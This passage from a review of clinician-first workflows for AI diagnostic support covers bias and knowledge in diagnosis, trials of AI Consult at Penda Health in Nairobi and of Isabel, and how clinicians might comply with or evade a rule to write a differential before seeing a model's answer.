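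Geoffrey Norman, who worked with Sherbino on the seminar trial, has long argued against teaching clinicians to avoid bias. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, puts knowledge at the center of diagnostic expertise. Fast thinking draws on experience of earlier patients and slow thinking on formal knowledge, and either can fail when the physician does not know enough. Hindsight can also distort studies that attribute past errors to bias, as Zwaan's experiment with the experts showed. Even deliberate attempts to bias physicians sometimes fail. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Mamede's availability bias in residents, which produced only a small number of biased errors.

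The two views lead to different expectations about a GP whose model wrongly suggests a chest infection.

| | If habits are the problem | If knowledge is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the suggestion | A GP who does not stop to check it, even one who knows embolism well | A GP who does not know which findings separate embolism from infection |
| Effect of a general warning | The GP checks and finds the error | The GP checks and still misses the error |
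| Best training | Recognizing when to think again | Learning the features that distinguish similar diseases |

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues had residents in Brazil practice telling similar-looking diseases apart. When the researchers later tried to induce availability bias, residents resisted it better on the group of diseases they had practiced. In a second experiment by Mamede's group, reported in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), residents who knew more about the distinguishing features gave fewer biased diagnoses. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers randomized which cases the residents saw, not how much they knew. Together, the experiments suggest that bias does the most harm when physicians know little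 about the diseases involved, so bias and lack of knowledge are not really competing explanations for diagnostic errors.

The evidence on AI advice fits this combined view. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others, as the knowledge view predicts. But ignorance alone does not easily explain harmful switches, because the physicians who gave up right answers in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues knew enough to reach those answers. They may not have known enough to defend them, which would require knowing why the model's alternative was wrong as well as why their own was right.

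If that is what happens, writing a differential first will better protect a GP who knows why a swollen calf points to embolism than one who listed embolism out of habit and cannot say what would distinguish it from an infection. Sánchez expects AI support to help most when it supplies relevant knowledge and makes competing diagnoses easier to tell apart, but none of the studies in his review tested this directly.

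### Courses on using AI

Training in AI literacy teaches physicians about the software rather than their own reasoning. Before the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, for example, physicians took a course that covered prompting and how to evaluate the output critically, but errors in the model's advice still lowered their scores.

Every physician in the trial had taken the AI training course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly with the flawed advice, or considerably worse.

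The trial by Everett and colleagues can't show whether teaching works either, because every physician watched the same demonstration. To find out whether a course improves physicians' judgment, researchers would have to randomize who takes it and give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to score responses to the two separately, because a course that only made physicians suspicious would reduce helpful switches as well as harmful ones.

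The older research gives some idea of what such a course should contain. Telling physicians that LLMs can be fluent and wrong, or that people trust machines too readily, resembles teaching them about named biases, which has mostly failed to improve diagnosis. Mamede's training suggests a different exercise, in which physicians would diagnose cases where a model had made a plausible error, decide whether to accept its answer, and then learn which finding should have ruled that answer out. After several cases of chest pain, they would know more about how to tell clots from infections, which would help them with or without a model. However, each exercise covers only a few diseases, and nobody knows in advance which diseases a model will get wrong.

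### What a written differential leaves out

Just listing possible diagnoses before consulting the model is not deliberate reflection. A GP can write "chest infection, pulmonary embolism, muscle strain" in a few seconds without looking again at any of the findings. The list may still be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) argues that considering several hypotheses from the start can reduce anchoring. Reducing confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, often takes more work, such as deliberately searching for evidence against the favored diagnosis, which a bare list does not include.

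Trials of the clinician-first workflow have differed in how much deliberate reflection they required. Xu and colleagues asked physicians only to enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Everett and colleagues had the clinician-first group complete a grid that required most of the steps of deliberate reflection, although it had no separate place for expected findings that were absent.

The AI-first physicians filled in the same grid, but with GPT-4's help. The trial therefore compared reflecting before the advice with reflecting after it, and nobody answered without reflecting. This may partly explain why the two orders produced similar scores. In a clinic where nobody has to complete a grid, a physician who reads the model's answer first might not reflect at all, and the difference between the orders could be larger than in the trial. The difference could also be smaller if physicians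 who write first only jot down a list.

A first differential would count as deliberate reflection only if the physician wrote at least two diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each and the expected findings that are missing, and then ranked the diagnoses again. After seeing the model's leading diagnosis, the physician should assess it in the same way. If the model suggests a chest infection, the GP who completed the table above has already written that it does not explain the swollen calf. If the model suggests something new, such as inflammation of the sac around the heart, the GP adds a row and checks for the findings expected with that diagnosis. No trial appears to have compared writing a full reflection with writing a bare list before seeing an LLM's advice, so the benefit of the extra writing in this setting is a guess based on modest effects elsewhere.

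## Whether a clinician-first rule can be kept in clinical work

In a trial, researchers can make sure physicians write a differential before they see the model's answer. A clinic has to rely on its software and on the cooperation of physicians who have other patients waiting. Field studies of diagnostic software give some idea of how well a clinician-first rule would work there, although the largest ones compared clinicians with and without a model, not clinicians who consulted it before or after writing their own diagnosis.

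### What the rule asks of a GP

The GP should write the differential after questioning and examining the woman with chest pain, but before telling her what she has. A list written earlier would not take her swollen calf into account. If the GP has already told her she has a chest infection, accepting the model's suggestion of an embolism means retracting that diagnosis in front of her. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes this problem at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi that tested its own LLM tool. In an early design, the model reviewed the visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to reverse them.

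The entry's length is a compromise between a bare list and a full reflection, which takes minutes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, writing first probably added 60 to 90 seconds per case, which would add 25 to 38 minutes a day for a GP who sees 25 patients.

The GP sees the model's answer only after saving an entry, and the software should send the model only the case, not the entry. The software can reject an entry that is blank or lists only one diagnosis, but it can't check whether the GP thought about what they typed.

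The record should keep the GP's first list, the model's list and the final list, each with a timestamp, and nobody should be able to edit the first list afterwards. When the GP changes a diagnosis, it helps to record a brief reason, such as "added embolism, swollen calf". Without one, a hospital can't distinguish a GP who reconsidered the findings from one who simply deferred to the model.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

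Penda's tool, AI Consult, comes close to a clinician-first product because clinicians record their own answer first, in notes they have to write anyway. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship but are not physicians. They type the history, tests, diagnosis and medicines into the patient's record. Each time they leave one of these fields, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far. It returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the entry or keep it.

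Clinicians always enter a diagnosis before the model comments on it. However, the model's input includes that diagnosis, which may bias its comments towards agreement. The model also comments on the history before the clinician enters a diagnosis, and those earlier comments could hint at a disease.

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, in 15 clinics, between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main period, from March 1.

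| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

For diagnosis, these figures imply errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. However, the raters saw only the notes, which AI Consult also made longer, and a better note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

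In the early weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it. The software also generated alerts for the clinicians without the tool but hid them. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach each other, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Towards the end, the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts began to leave more of them unresolved again.

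Clinicians with AI Consult also began triggering fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which a first review came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians were learning from the tool, which would be the opposite of deskilling. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning what to type to avoid a pop-up. The study had no later period without the tool to show what they had retained.

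### The randomized trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

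Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the control group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and they estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

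A panel of family physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). This agrees with the earlier study, but here too the higher ratings may reflect better notes rather than better diagnoses. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

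The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts is more informative about how clinicians respond to advice. The panel rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore ignored at least 150 good alerts, even if the 232 included all 82 that were neutral or bad. In these clinics, the failure to use good advice was a bigger problem than the risk of following bad advice.

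But red alerts cover only the cases that the model flagged. In the earlier study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was green. A clinician who treats a green rating as confirmation would miss these errors.

Neither study shows whether entering a diagnosis first protected clinicians from the model's errors, because no group saw the model's diagnosis before entering its own. Both do show that software can collect a first diagnosis at every visit without an extra form. The effect on time per visit is less clear. In the first study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, but Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

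### How often clinicians ask for advice

Writing a diagnosis first can help only when the clinician then consults the model, so a rule that discourages consultation could lose more correct diagnoses than it gains. With the invented model A, a clinician alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, compared with 81 in the clinician-first workflow and 82 in the AI-first workflow. If having to write first means that clinicians consult the model in only half the cases, they get about 75 or 76 right. With the weaker model B, clinician-first still does better after the same drop in use, with 71 cases right compared with 69 when clinicians use the AI-first workflow in every case.

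The 2% figure for Isabel comes from *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006), which gave junior doctors at four English hospital units a version of Isabel that enforced the clinician-first order. Doctors entered the child's findings and their own diagnoses, tests and treatments on one screen. The next screen showed Isabel's suggestions, and the doctors could not go back to the first.

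| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 6,903 |
| Attempts to open Isabel | 595 |
| Successful logins | 226 |
| First screen completed | 177 |
| Both screens completed | 125 |

Doctors wanted advice in about 9% of cases and completed the process in about 2%. Most of the drop came from failed logins, because the hospitals had too few computers, slow connections and missing internet passwords. But 101 of the 226 successful logins ended before the doctor completed the second screen. Many doctors complained that the trial version was cumbersome because it made them record all their decisions first. Some had used ordinary Isabel, which did not require this. Ramnarayan and colleagues concede that the requirement may have reduced use, but they had no comparison group without it.

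Doctors who finished seem to have benefited. In 104 cases with medical records, the share of work-ups that lacked an important diagnosis fell from 45% to 33%, and no doctor deleted an important diagnosis. The doctors spent a median of 98 seconds on the second screen.

Use of an optional tool can grow substantially and vary widely, even within one company. Before AI Consult ran automatically, Penda's clinicians had to click a button to get advice from GPT-4. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that by September of that year, clinicians used the tool in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another.

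The American Medical Association's *physician ai sentiment report* found that 17% of the roughly 1,700 physicians it surveyed in 2026 used AI for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, from the vendor Wolters Kluwer, gives 41% of doctors, but its category also includes checking drug interactions. Both figures count a physician who asks a model once a month the same as one who asks about every patient, so neither can be compared with Isabel's 2% of patients.

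### Ways around the rule

A GP can satisfy the software without following the rule, and sometimes the rule fails although the GP has done nothing wrong.

| What happens | What the records would show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The GP types a token entry to unlock the answer | Entries made within seconds, and the same diagnosis for many patients | The case was simple |
| The GP asks a model on their phone first | First lists that match the clinic's model unusually often and rarely change | The GP is a good diagnostician |
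| Note-taking software suggests a diagnosis | A draft note that contains the diagnosis and is older than the GP's list | The GP said the diagnosis aloud and the software wrote it down |
| The patient brings a chatbot's diagnosis | Nothing, unless somebody writes it down | The patient is trying to help |

Token entries also make the log unreliable as evidence of how much the model helps. Suppose a GP types "chest infection" for every cough and then copies whatever the model suggests. In the log, the model will appear to have corrected the GP often, although the GP never formed an opinion. A hospital that uses such logs to count changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one will overestimate the model's benefit. Requiring longer entries would not solve this, since the GP could have another LLM write a convincing differential in a few seconds.

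Consulting a model on a phone before writing a diagnosis is hard to prove from any one case but may be detectable over many. Suppose a GP working alone would agree with the clinic's model for 62% of patients, as in the earlier example of chest infections, but copies a similar model's answer in 30% of cases. Agreement would rise to about 73%. Over 100 patients, chance alone can move the figure by about 10 points in either direction, so this 11-point rise would be just large enough to notice. But the hospital would need to know the GP's usual rate of agreement, and the rise would be harder to detect if the model on the phone were different from the clinic's. The hospital might learn more from an anonymous survey.

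Note-taking software is a growing source of unrequested suggestions. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Wolters Kluwer reports that 44% of doctors use programs that listen to the visit and draft the note. If the draft includes an assessment, the GP may read a model's diagnosis before writing their own. The hospital can prevent this by having the program draft only the history and examination until the GP has saved a differential.

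A clinician-first rule can't stop a patient from mentioning a chatbot's answer before the physician has written a diagnosis. The neurologist Asaithambi (2026), in *When the AI diagnosis arrives before the patient does*, describes a man who came to the hospital already certain of the diagnosis an AI program had given him. He also cites a survey in which half of physicians said their patients at least occasionally mention using AI tools before a visit. The physician can still write a differential in these cases, but it is no longer independent of a model. If physicians recorded what the patient was told and by which program, researchers could separate these visits from the rest.

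The timing can also go wrong when clinicians write up visits late, as some at Penda were used to doing. A patient might have gone to collect medicines before the clinician entered them and received any feedback. Under a clinician-first rule, such a clinician would write before consulting the model every time, but too late for its answer to affect the care. The records would show medicines handed out before the clinician saved the differential. Penda coached its clinicians to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

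### Which patients justify the extra time

Writing a diagnosis first takes about the same time for every patient, but most of the benefit goes to a few. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and writing first takes 75 seconds per patient. On the earlier estimate, writing first for all 100 patients might prevent at most two wrong diagnoses and would take about two hours. If GPs wrote first for only 20 of the patients, and those 20 included one of the two who would benefit, it would take 25 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard to defend a rule that GPs write first for every patient with a sore throat.

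Opponents of a universal rule add that clinicians would evade it. The complaints about Isabel lend this some support, and Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts if the software issues too many. A GP who has typed a token entry for 20 patients with colds may, out of habit, do the same for a woman with chest pain.

However, under a selective rule someone must choose which patients get a written differential, and clinicians may choose badly. The clinicians whom Obong'o and colleagues interviewed tended to skip AI Consult when a case looked familiar, and the researchers warn that overconfidence will make tools that wait for a request less effective. Similarly, a GP who is sure that the woman has an infection would decide that she doesn't need a written differential. In the Isabel study, doctors' ratings of how useful the advice had been correlated only weakly (0.28)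 with how much their work-ups had improved.

Tying the rule to facts that the software can detect is safer. Chest pain, breathlessness and abdominal pain are reasonable triggers, because each has common harmless causes and rarer dangerous ones. A second visit for a problem that has not gone away is also a reasonable trigger. How serious a case looks may be a poor guide, since Korom and colleagues found no obvious relationship between physicians' ratings of urgency and the tool's benefit.

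Software could also use the model's answer to select the cases that need a fuller differential. The GP would enter a working diagnosis for every patient, as the record already requires, and the software would compare it with the model's answer without showing that answer. It would prompt the GP for a fuller differential, with findings for and against each diagnosis, only if the two differed, and would then reveal the model's answer. This would spare the GP the extra writing in most routine cases. It would also give the GP some reason to reconsider alone, although the prompt itself would reveal that the two diagnoses differ.

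This design fails when the GP and the model make the same mistake. If the GP's notes don't mention the patient's calf and both settle on a chest infection, the software won't prompt the GP for anything. A fixed trigger for chest pain would still apply to the patient, so a clinic would need both. Before adopting either, the clinic could assign some clinicians to the selective rule and others to a universal one, then count how often each group opens the model and how many diagnoses each group gets right.
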